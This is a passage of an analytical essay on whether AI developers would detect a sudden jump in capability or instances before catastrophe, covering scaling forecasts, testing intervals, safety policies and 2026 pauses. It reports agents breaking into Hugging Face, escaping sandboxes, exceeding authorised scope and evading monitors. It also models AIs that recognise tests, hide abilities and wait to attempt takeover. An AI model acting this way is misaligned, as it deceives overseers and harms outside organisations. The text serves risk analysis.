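Premise 4 is that the developers do not break the jump into tested steps, or that their tests miss the danger. Engineers have reasons besides safety to increase the size of training runs gradually. For example, a failed large run wastes a lot of money. Most of these reasons do not apply when a company only wants to run more instances of a model it has already trained.

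### Pilot runs

Engineers have to choose many settings, such as the learning rate, before training starts. With a small model they can try dozens of values and keep the best, but a large model may cost too much to train even twice. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes methods for finding good settings on small pilot models and using them to set up the large one. Epoch AI says that developers want to know how well an algorithm scales before they build much more hardware for it.

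The best learning rate usually changes with the size of the model, so engineers can't just copy it from a small model to a large one. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Korean company Kakao dealt with this for a model with 155 billion parameters. Kakao adjusted the starting values and learning rate of each part of the model according to the width of its layers. The same learning rate then worked best for models from 0.6 billion to 30.7 billion parameters, whereas without the adjustment the best rate shifted as models got wider.

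The best rate also depends on how much text the model is trained on. The researchers made five small training runs on limited amounts of text, plotted the logarithm of the best rate against the logarithm of the amount of text, and extended the straight line to 10 trillion tokens. The final run used about 98 times as much compute as the five small runs combined.

A developer making a sudden jump might need to change settings that this method doesn't cover. The researchers kept the number of layers fixed, because settings transfer unreliably to models with more layers. They also didn't try to predict the best batch size, because published results on it conflict. A run on a thousand times as many processors would probably need more layers and larger batches.

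Pilot runs can also mislead a team that does too few of them. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked the forecasts on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they could not fit a reliable law. With 64 combinations they could see the law, but it forecast poorly, and with 256 its forecasts were accurate. Small models need this much tuning because few settings suit them. For the smallest model, only 7.9 per cent of combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1 per cent for a model with 134 million parameters. Poor tuning can therefore make a good method look weak in small runs, and a new algorithm might do much better at full size than its inventors expected.

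### Forecasts from smaller runs

Developers also use small runs to predict how well a large model will perform. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a well-known example. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss with the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is training compute, c is the irreducible loss, and a and b are constants. OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was very accurate.

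OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would write correct programs on part of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. This time the smaller models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the formula was

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. Suppose a small model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, so that −log(pass rate) is 4.6 with natural logarithms. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplies that number by 0.65, a thousandfold increase brings it down to about 1.26, which corresponds to a pass rate of 28 per cent. A model that nearly always fails can therefore reveal how a much larger one will do, provided that it succeeds often enough for somebody to measure the rate.

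The GPT-4 forecast covered a thousandfold increase in compute, the same factor as in the overnight scenario. But it included only problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once in many attempts. OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of the forecasts it registered in advance, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI also found that some abilities were hard to predict. For example, earlier models had got worse with size on Hindsight Neglect, a task from a competition to find tests that larger models do worse on, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

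The problems OpenAI left out more closely resemble those that matter for a takeoff. If no small model has run a research project by itself, developers have no pass rate to extrapolate from. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39 per cent of tasks scaled reliably. They also cite evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they reach the same loss. This helps developers who already have another model with that loss, but they have no such model to compare with the first one to reach a new low.

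### Hardware failures

Large training runs break down often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, on about 16,000 GPUs, stopped 466 times in 54 days. Of these interruptions, 419 were unexpected, and confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78 per cent of those. Because all the GPUs work together on each update, one faulty GPU can force the whole job to restart. Meta still kept the run productive more than 90 per cent of the time by shortening restarts and diagnosing faults quickly.

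Meta's figures amount to one unexpected interruption every three hours, or one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a run on 1,000 GPUs would stop about every two days and a run on 1,000,000 about every three minutes. If restarting took longer than three minutes, the larger run would make no progress. An overnight move to training one model on a million processors would therefore probably fail unless the software could keep running without the broken parts.

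Failure rates depend on engineering as well as on the number of GPUs. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs at Meta, which is much worse than the Llama 3 figures suggest. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes hardware problems almost every week even in a run on 480 GPUs. The team kept spare machines ready and restarted from the latest saved copy of the model.

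Some faults produce no error message. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, recorded 5,948 of these in three months on 9,600 GPUs, along with 38,236 faults that did produce one. ByteDance detected the silent faults from sudden rises in the loss or the gradient, when the faults were already damaging the model. Its training was still productive 97 per cent of the time, so engineers can solve many of these problems once they have seen them.

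Hardware failures disrupt separate instances much less than they disrupt a large training run. If a chip fails, only the instances on that chip or its immediate group stop. Hardware failures therefore give developers a strong reason to increase the size of training runs in steps, but little reason to be cautious about starting more instances.

### Staged release

Developers also widen access to a finished model gradually. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. OpenAI first trains and tests the model in closed environments, then has its staff use it for practical work, and finally gives people outside the company access. OpenAI requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) also proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning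 run (training by reward for good results) continues.

Releasing a model to more people can uncover abilities that company tests missed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the Google DeepMind paper that assumes approximate continuity, gives this as a reason to deploy models in rounds. When thousands of people try different tasks, somebody is likely to find what a small team overlooked. But the public never gets to test an AI that helps only with a company's own research.

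### More instances of the same model

A company can run more copies of a finished model without the work that makes training gradual, such as tuning settings and forecasting loss. Hardware failures also hardly matter. In the earlier one-gigawatt example, the company goes from a thousand test copies to nearly three million. If safety tests are required only when a company trains a new model, it can make this increase without testing.

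OpenAI's stages might not catch such a jump either. They differ mainly in who uses the model and what it can access, so a company could start a million more agents without leaving the internal stage. In 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our preparedness framework* said that the company could improve its models "sometimes without major new training runs", and gave this as a reason to test more often. This reason does not clearly extend to running more copies of the same model.

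The company could increase the number of copies in steps, and test at each one, with little delay. If it multiplied the number by four each time, it could go from a thousand to three million in six steps, with five stops on the way. Observing the copies for a day at each stop would delay the full number by less than a week. Software companies often release an update to a small share of their customers first, mainly to catch crashes. A company that thought the number of agents mattered could use the same procedure to watch what larger and larger groups of them do.

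People outside the company can also improve every existing instance at once. Shah and colleagues describe a case in which users discover a technique that makes a released model much more capable and needs only ordinary access to the company's service. The model's users would suddenly have abilities that had never been tested for safety, although the developer had not chosen to take a step.

### How large a step can be

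The benefit of testing in steps depends on how much ability each step adds. If ability grows by r standard deviations of human performance for each tenfold increase in effective compute, then multiplying effective compute by k adds

r × log10(k)

A fourfold step is about 0.6 of a tenfold one on this logarithmic scale, so it adds about 0.6 standard deviations at Greenblatt's current estimate of one standard deviation per tenfold increase. It would add about 2.4 to 3.6 at the rate he can imagine near human level, which is four to six standard deviations per tenfold increase.

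Suppose that tests can first reveal a danger at a certain level of ability, and that the AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe three standard deviations above it. A useful warning requires at least one test within this range. The average number of tests that fall inside it is 3 divided by the gain per step:

| Step size | 1 standard deviation per tenfold | 4 per tenfold | 6 per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
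| 2-fold | 10 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 4-fold | 5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 6-fold | 3.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 10-fold | 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1,000-fold | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

An average below 1 is also the chance of getting any warning, if the steps could start at any point relative to the range. At the highest return, developers would miss the range about one time in six with fourfold steps and half the time with tenfold steps. They would have to keep each step below about 3.2-fold to be sure of one test inside the range at that return, and below about 1.8-fold to be sure of two. A range twice as wide would double every number in the table.

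Smaller steps take more compute in total if each one requires training a new model. With fourfold steps, the earlier runs together add about a third to the compute used by the final run, while twofold steps double the total. Developers can avoid most of this extra compute by testing one large model at several points during its training. A model a quarter of the way through its training has used a quarter of the compute, though it may perform somewhat worse than a smaller model that has finished training with the same amount.

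Developers can also choose the wrong step size because they measure the return too late. If they had seen a return of one standard deviation per tenfold increase in computing, fourfold steps would seem to give plenty of warning. But if the return rose to six standard deviations just as AI reached human level, the same steps would be too large, and developers might discover this only after taking one.

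### What developers' policies require

Several companies once set fixed limits on how far training could go between tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of further improvement to a finished model. By May 2025, Anthropic's policy still used the fourfold interval for new models but allowed six months of improvements to accumulate before a full reassessment.

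Anthropic's first policy also set the alarm threshold below the dangerous level, aiming for a buffer of a sixfold increase in effective compute. After a fourfold step, a developer could then increase compute another 1.5-fold while the testers worked. A thousandfold jump would exceed such a buffer by a factor of about 170.

The company did not always meet its own requirements. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes Anthropic's statement that it completed one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one area had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. A three-day delay matters little when progress is slow, but as progress speeds up, effective compute grows more between tests held at fixed intervals. If effective compute grows eightfold a year, as in an earlier example, it grows 1.7-fold in three months. If progress became ten times as fast, it would grow 180-fold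 in three months, and a developer who tested at every fourfold increase would have to test every 24 days.

The newer policies rely more on judgement about what a model can do. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 sets its thresholds by models' abilities or by how people use them. It says that Anthropic can't yet specify in much detail, in advance, which tests will decide whether a model has crossed one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) says that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including after release. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe forecasting when a model will reach a dangerous ability and using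 the forecast to decide when protections must be ready.

None of the intervals above is based on the number of instances, and neither are Anthropic's current thresholds. One threshold concerns AI that a company relies on heavily and gives wide access to sensitive systems. A large increase in copies could lead to both that reliance and that access. A model crosses another threshold, for AI research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Extra processors don't make each copy cheaper to run, so adding them would not take a model past this threshold.

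The research threshold can also be met by a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which a jump in instances could cause. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold total. At double the pace, the total would be 81-fold. If compute still grew threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of usual progress in one (3 × 3 × 3). In the research model discussed earlier, with λ at 0.5, this requires nine times the research effort. If AI had been supplying a tenth of that effort, the company would need 81 times as many AI instances doing research, even before accounting for limits on experiments and the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

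A large developer could manage an 81-fold increase without a new model. But Anthropic's definition requires that automation, rather than factors such as extra compute, plausibly caused much of the acceleration. An overnight increase in AI researchers would involve both automation and extra compute, so Anthropic would still have to decide whether it met the definition.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

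Even frequent tests give little warning if an ability is absent at one size and strong at the next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the dispute over whether this happens. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", such as reasoning in several steps and some programming tasks. Models do no better than chance at these until model size or compute passes some threshold, and then they do much better.

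Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers score the answers. A score that requires every token to be right can rise sharply while accuracy on each token improves steadily, as in the earlier arithmetic of long tasks. A score that gave credit for each correct token would have risen smoothly.

This explanation accounts for many sudden jumps in scores, but it doesn't remove the danger. Shah and colleagues point out that people usually care about the all-or-nothing result, because a program with one serious mistake may not work. They also suggest that researchers may find the smoother measure only after the jump, when they know what to look for. A hacker who needs ten correct steps gets nothing from nine, so the all-or-nothing score can be the better guide to what the AI can do in practice.

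Averages over many tasks are easier to predict than results on single tasks. Shah and colleagues cite Gadre and colleagues, who used models with a twentieth of the compute to forecast the average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point. They also cite Owen, whose forecasts of combined test scores over a tenfold increase in compute were off by up to 20 points. On single tasks, most reported jumps were no larger than 50 points. Shah and colleagues searched the literature and found only a few cases of a model going from chance to over 90 per cent in one step. In their two examples, a set of arithmetic word problems for GPT-3 and Hindsight Neglect for GPT-4, training compute rose roughly tenfold or more.

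They conclude that very large jumps are rare, particularly when developers measure at close intervals. This is good evidence for testing in small steps, but it is much less reassuring about an overnight thousandfold increase in computing, which skips the measurements in between. Google DeepMind's approach can tolerate surprises that are infrequent, limited to a narrow ability, and too small to take a model from useless to reliable.

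Newer work suggests that a smooth average can hide sudden changes within one model. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on some tasks starts to improve only after the loss falls below a certain value. A developer who knew that value could use a scaling law to calculate when a model would reach it, but nobody knows the value for an ability that no model has shown.

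Chance also affects whether a model of a given size gains an ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size that differed only in their random starting values. It builds on earlier evidence that, on many tasks, some models succeed reliably while others of the same size fail completely. Larger models are more likely to succeed. Within a single run, an ability could appear abruptly when the model learned to connect the relevant parts of the text.

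A developer who relies on one pilot model can therefore miss an ability that another model of the same size would have. If one training run in ten produces the ability, a single pilot will miss it 90 per cent of the time, and the developer would need 22 pilots for a 90 per cent chance of seeing it. These models are tiny by current standards, so the pattern may be weaker in larger ones. But many new methods begin with small models, where a thousandfold jump in training compute is most realistic.

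Changes made after the main training make forecasting even harder. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that these changes can shift performance a great deal without more compute for the main training, so models with similar training compute can perform very differently. Compute often predicts accuracy well in experiments that hold everything else constant, but in practice developers change their methods between models, and the trends frequently break.

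### Tests with too few attempts

A test can also underestimate an AI if the testers use less hardware than its future users will. The experiments with repeated attempts showed that a model that nearly always fails may still succeed once in thousands of attempts. ConductAtlas quotes Anthropic's admission that some of its past tests lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which a model makes several attempts and the best one counts. Those tests therefore missed an improvement that is easy to get with extra processors.

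If a model fails all n independent attempts in a test, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 failures, the rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, and an owner who then made a million attempts might succeed 3,000 times. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the testers would need about 3 million failed attempts. A safety test that was large enough before a jump in hardware can therefore be too small afterwards, even if the model has not changed.

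Testers don't always have to match the owner's hardware, because results often improve predictably with the number of attempts. Shah and colleagues cite experiments with AlphaZero, a game-playing program, in which more search during play could predictably make up for less training. Testers could measure success with 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts and extend the curve. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a related method, PassUntil, which measures very low success rates in small models and uses them to forecast how larger models will perform. Such methods need a reliable way to check the answers and at least a few successes, or a good substitute for them.

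More hardware can also help with testing. A company that acquires a million processors could use all of them on the first day to test the AI for dangerous abilities. Three million attempts would be only three per processor, though each attempt at a long task might need several processors for many hours. But while processors are being used for testing, they can't do the work the company wanted them for.

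### Models that recognise tests

All of these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Anthropic warns in its current policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". A model that recognises a test could hide an ability or follow rules that it would break in ordinary use, like the AI in Yudkowsky's example that acts only when it can conceal everything. Anthropic also says that AI might do much of the research behind risk assessments, and that people should then consider whether an AI has altered the evidence.

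Small steps help with this problem if the ability to recognise tests grows gradually. Weaker models would sometimes try to cheat and get caught, which would warn developers to improve the tests. After an overnight jump in training compute, developers would be comparing a model that could not recognise the tests with one that perhaps could. They might see no change in behaviour and wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

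Besides testing behaviour, developers can examine a model's written reasoning. OpenAI checks whether its monitors can detect bad behaviour from this reasoning as well as from the model's actions. Cheating is much easier to catch when the intention to cheat appears in the reasoning. But this monitoring works only as long as such intentions do appear there, so developers have to check it again as models change.

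A jump in the number of instances creates another difference between tests and real use. If an AI's strategy works only when thousands of copies cooperate, the AI has no reason to try it in a test with ten, even if it notices no subtle signs that it is being tested.

### Many agents at once

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents being tested took part. The incident shows that a large share of a group of agents can join in behaviour their developers did not intend. Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed this.

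A smaller test might not have given a warning. Suppose each agent independently has a one in 1,000 chance of starting an attack, and the others can join once it begins. In a test with 12 agents, the chance that any of them starts one is about 1 per cent. With 1,200 agents, it is about 70 per cent. The larger group is therefore likely to attack, even though its agents are no more capable or reckless than those in the smaller test.

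The break-in also happened during a test, so testing at full scale can itself cause harm. Developers have to run large groups of agents to see how they behave. If they start with 10 agents and go on to 100 and 1,000, they can improve the containment between rounds, which they can't do if the first test uses a million.

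## Whether careful developers would avoid a catastrophe

Premise 5 is that the developers' care does not prevent the catastrophe. The hopeful view is that people who took the danger seriously would see it coming and stop in time. That argument has five steps, and each depends on an assumption:

| What a careful developer does | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Expects that more processors could make the AI much more capable | They see a danger in running more copies, as well as in training a larger model |
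| Adds hardware in small steps | They control the hardware, and no single step takes the AI from its first warning sign to disaster |
| Sees warning signs | A dangerous AI gives itself away before it can do serious harm |
| Understands the signs in time | Somebody examines the evidence before the next step and reads it correctly |
| Stops until there is a remedy | They can bear the cost, a remedy exists, and nobody else carries on |

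In case testing misses the danger, a developer can also confine the AI, monitor it and keep the means to shut it down. Suppose each protection fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail once in a thousand times. But all three run on software, and an AI that can break one is probably good at breaking software in general. If the second and third each fail half the time once the first has failed, the chance that all three fail rises to one in 40.

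### Testing an AI before it is dangerous

In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), Yudkowsky argues that people have to get the design right on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI that could kill everybody if its goals were wrong. If they got it wrong, nobody would be left to try again. All earlier tests are on AIs that could not have killed everybody. We would expect an AI with safe goals to behave well in those tests, but we would expect the same of an AI with dangerous goals that was waiting until it could succeed.

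An AI's behaviour might change abruptly as its chance of a successful takeover rises. Suppose it would gain G from success and lose L if people caught it, and its chance of success is p. Attacking is the better choice only if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, so p must be above L/(G + L). If L is four times G, the threshold is 80 per cent, so the AI would behave perfectly with a 79 per cent chance of success but attack with an 81 per cent chance.

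The usual reply is that an AI changes very little from one step to the next. Developers who have studied it at one size know roughly what it can do at twice that size, and its goals have probably not changed much either. These small differences are a good reason to expect similar abilities, as Google DeepMind does in its assumption of approximate continuity. They are a weaker reason to expect similar behaviour, because behaviour can change abruptly even when abilities and goals do not.

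Some copies might overestimate their chances and attack too early, which would give developers a warning. For example, 1,000 copies might have estimates that scatter around the true chance of success with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If they attack when their estimate is above 80 per cent, the first attempt comes when the true chance is about 50 per cent, so it is as likely as not to cause the catastrophe. If they attack above 40 per cent, the first attempt comes at about 10 per cent, and people would survive to learn from it about nine times out of ten. Early attacks are therefore much more likely to be a useful warning if the AIs are willing to act on low odds.

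The AIs of 2026 look rash. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the agents that attacked Hugging Face as a swarm that pursued targets unrelated to its task, though nobody was hurt. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The hopeful argument requires misbehaviour to come well before the ability to cause a disaster, and in this case it did. But we cannot tell from the incident whether any other AI held back.

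Developers might also mistake an AI's caution for good intentions. In the 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky predicts that an AI that partly understands its situation will avoid some of the actions its operators would object to, and that the operators will mostly be pleased. They could tell the difference by observing what the AI does when it believes nobody is watching, but only while they can still fool it.

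Methods of control can also stop working between one step and the next. Davidson warned Anthropic's staff in a 2023 talk that progress might speed up just when dangerous abilities were appearing and alignment techniques (methods for giving an AI the goals its developers intend) were starting to fail. For example, training an AI on people's ratings of its answers works only while people can judge the answers. The method could therefore work on one system and fail on another that is only slightly more capable.

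### What a pause provides

Stopping does not by itself make an AI safe. Yudkowsky expects that even operators who recognise the danger and back off will be unable to align the system. They would then have to stay stopped indefinitely or carry on without a remedy. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* supports this pessimism by arguing that developers grow AIs through training instead of designing them part by part, and that nobody is close to knowing how to grow one that reliably cares about what they intend.

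The same page refers to Soares's view that alignment research needs serial effort. A million processors can't shorten that kind of work much, but a pause would give researchers time to do it. If Soares is right, though, the pause might have to last for years.

Amodei thinks extra time for alignment research has become more useful since 2023. He says a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them for alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By September 2026, he thought current models could teach researchers a great deal and that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

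A short pause can produce evidence. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 and set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found and used unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services to escape, move between systems, communicate across barriers and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the faults and said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. These repairs make an AI harder to misuse and easier to contain, but they don't change what it tries to do.

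This kind of care slows progress more when progress is faster. Suppose a developer spends six weeks checking after every fourfold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grows eightfold a year, a fourfold increase takes eight months, so the checks slow progress by about 15 per cent. At ten times that pace, a fourfold increase takes 24 days, so the checks slow progress by 64 per cent. A company that accepted the smaller slowdown might refuse the larger one.

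### Less careful rivals

One careful developer is not enough if several can build a dangerous AI. If each of five developers has an independent 0.9 probability of being careful, the probability that all five are careful is 0.9^5, or about 0.59.

| Chance that each developer is careful | All of 2 | All of 5 | All of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

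Developers probably do not act independently, because they hire from the same group of people, read the same research and may have to obey the same laws. If one shared cause made all five careful or all five careless, the probability would stay at 90 per cent. However, a mistake in a shared standard would affect every developer that follows it. Anyone who steals a finished model also counts as another developer, and would probably not be careful.

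A careless rival also has to reach the dangerous level before the careful developers find a remedy or a defence, so the size of the careful developers' lead matters. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Two six-week delays would use up nearly all of a three-month lead. If progress became ten times as fast for everybody, which is when caution would matter most, the same lead in ability would give them only nine days.

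Careful companies may be able to change what their rivals do. Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He admits that it works best for a company in the lead and that leading also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi considers even Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate" and doubts that setting such an example justifies speeding up the race.

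An agreement to slow down together would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of slowing down, but it might be illegal, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce can look like a cartel. UA.News's Chinese edition reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. Amodei wants a law that binds every frontier company, because a single holdout could endanger the public.

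A law would work only if somebody could check compliance. Chan and colleagues advise governments to prepare ways of verifying domestic and international agreements, because competition pushes companies to race ahead. They also warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except the one it favours.

### Standards of care

What counts as careful varies a great deal. The most demanding standard comes from Yudkowsky's "Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects", which he wrote in 2017 and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2022. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Yudkowsky asks for:

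- trustworthy command, meaning that the people with legal and practical control can be trusted with the technology and can refuse to go ahead
- research closure, the ability to keep discoveries inside the project
- security strong enough to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the code
- a credible commitment to the common good
- an alignment mindset, which requires somebody with technical control who can invent deep new safety measures, and staff who all expect the problem to be very hard
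- enough resources to stay at least a year ahead of less cautious projects.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia" (2017) explains the kind of thinking he wants from developers. An ordinarily paranoid engineer imagines an attack and blocks it, for example by encrypting the password file in case somebody steals it. An engineer with a security mindset tries to make the system's safety depend on as few assumptions as possible. They might store only scrambled versions of the passwords that nobody can readily unscramble, so that there is no password list to steal. Applied to hardware, ordinary paranoia means testing the AI for every known danger before adding processors. A security mindset also requires an argument for why adding them would be safe even if the AI had an ability that no test covered.

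By this standard, a developer who adds hardware in small steps and tests at each step is still not careful enough. The standard also requires a year's lead, which no current company seems to have if Amodei is right about how close the American companies are to each other.

Davidson asked for much less in his 2023 talk. He wanted companies to track whether software progress was accelerating, test whether AI could do difficult AI research alone, and measure how much it raised staff productivity. They were also to have protections such as outside oversight and better information security ready by the time these measurements showed warning signs. His plan relies on good measurement and preparation, and it doesn't require companies to argue that the AI would be safe if the measurements missed something.

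Standards also differ in who has to prove what. In September 2026, OpenAI said that if it found that going ahead posed an unacceptable safety risk, it would respond, including by slowing or stopping work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. Under this rule, work continues until OpenAI finds such a risk. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed a stricter rule, which UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes as flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may surpass people. Before moving up a level, a company would have to show that it had reliable protections for that level, starting with evidence that people could see and understand what the model was doing.

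OpenAI suggested measuring a model's capability by its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. In the earlier example, where a thousandfold increase in training compute lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.79, perplexity falls from 7.4 to 6.0. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies calculate it differently, which makes comparisons hard. Perplexity also has a serious weakness for the overnight scenario, because running a million more copies of a model doesn't change its perplexity.

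Amodei's proposed law has the same gap. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that companies would have to assess risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using it internally, and that regulators could block training, internal use or release. These rules would not apply again if a company decided to run a thousand times as many copies of a model it already used internally.

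His plan to slow self-improvement comes closer. For the first 60 to 90 days, or longer if a qualified agency extended the period, companies could not use a much more capable new model to help develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version voluntarily. This addresses the largest quick jump described earlier, in which a company finishes training and turns the whole cluster over to AI researchers. Work on new capabilities could not start right away, so the developers would have time to study the model. But once the period ended, the rule would let the company start all three million copies at once. Chan and colleagues come nearest to addressing that. They want governments to pace and constrain increases in automated AI research, possibly by limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given period.

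### What companies did in 2026

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which makes a pause least likely when the race is closest.

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company probably lost much of its lead of several months as a result. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse of the model, but it doesn't reduce the danger from copies running inside the company.

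The summer's pauses followed incidents. OpenAI began training several new research models in May and June, and one of them later drove the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July and says the company worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had noticed the attack first and made it public four days earlier. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during faulty tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. The tests dated back to April, so some of the breaches may have gone unnoticed for months.

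OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that the company was also responding to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs and tests to check the model's behaviour and its own safeguards. The company saw a warning, stopped before the largest step and tested at a smaller size, which is close to what the hopeful argument describes. Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks that summer, along with outside tests of hacking ability.

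In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI's 11-day pause ended on 1 October, so it must have begun on about 20 September, when the Press Trust of India says the incident happened. OpenAI had taken a week to identify an earlier problem, but this time it stopped work at roughly the time the problem occurred. Later that month, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

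The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports, however, that two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, so Hugging Face was not the only outsider affected.

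Amodei announced Anthropic's latest delay on 30 November. The company had put off pretraining (the main stage of training, on large amounts of data) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports him saying that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and began moving over 100 more employees to safety-related work. It may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. If a lead of a few months does not count as significant, Anthropic was more cautious than its February policy required.

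Outsiders cannot easily check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. But the blog accepts that something was postponed, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in an October filing to investors, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic released two new models on 9 November. Amodei also presents his company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

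These cases show that developers will give up some time and money for safety. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down has a competitive cost. But no pause stopped all of a company's research, and none tested whether a company would stay stopped for a year while a rival overtook it. How much a delay achieves also depends on the pace of progress. The table shows how much effective compute would have grown during each period, if it was growing eightfold a year or ten times as fast as that:

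| Length of delay | Growth held back at the ordinary pace | Growth held back at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days (OpenAI, September) | 1.06-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 14 days (Anthropic's waiting period) | 1.08-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Six weeks (Anthropic, from November) | 1.3-fold | 11-fold |
| 90 days (longest initial wait in Amodei's proposal) | 1.7-fold | 170-fold |

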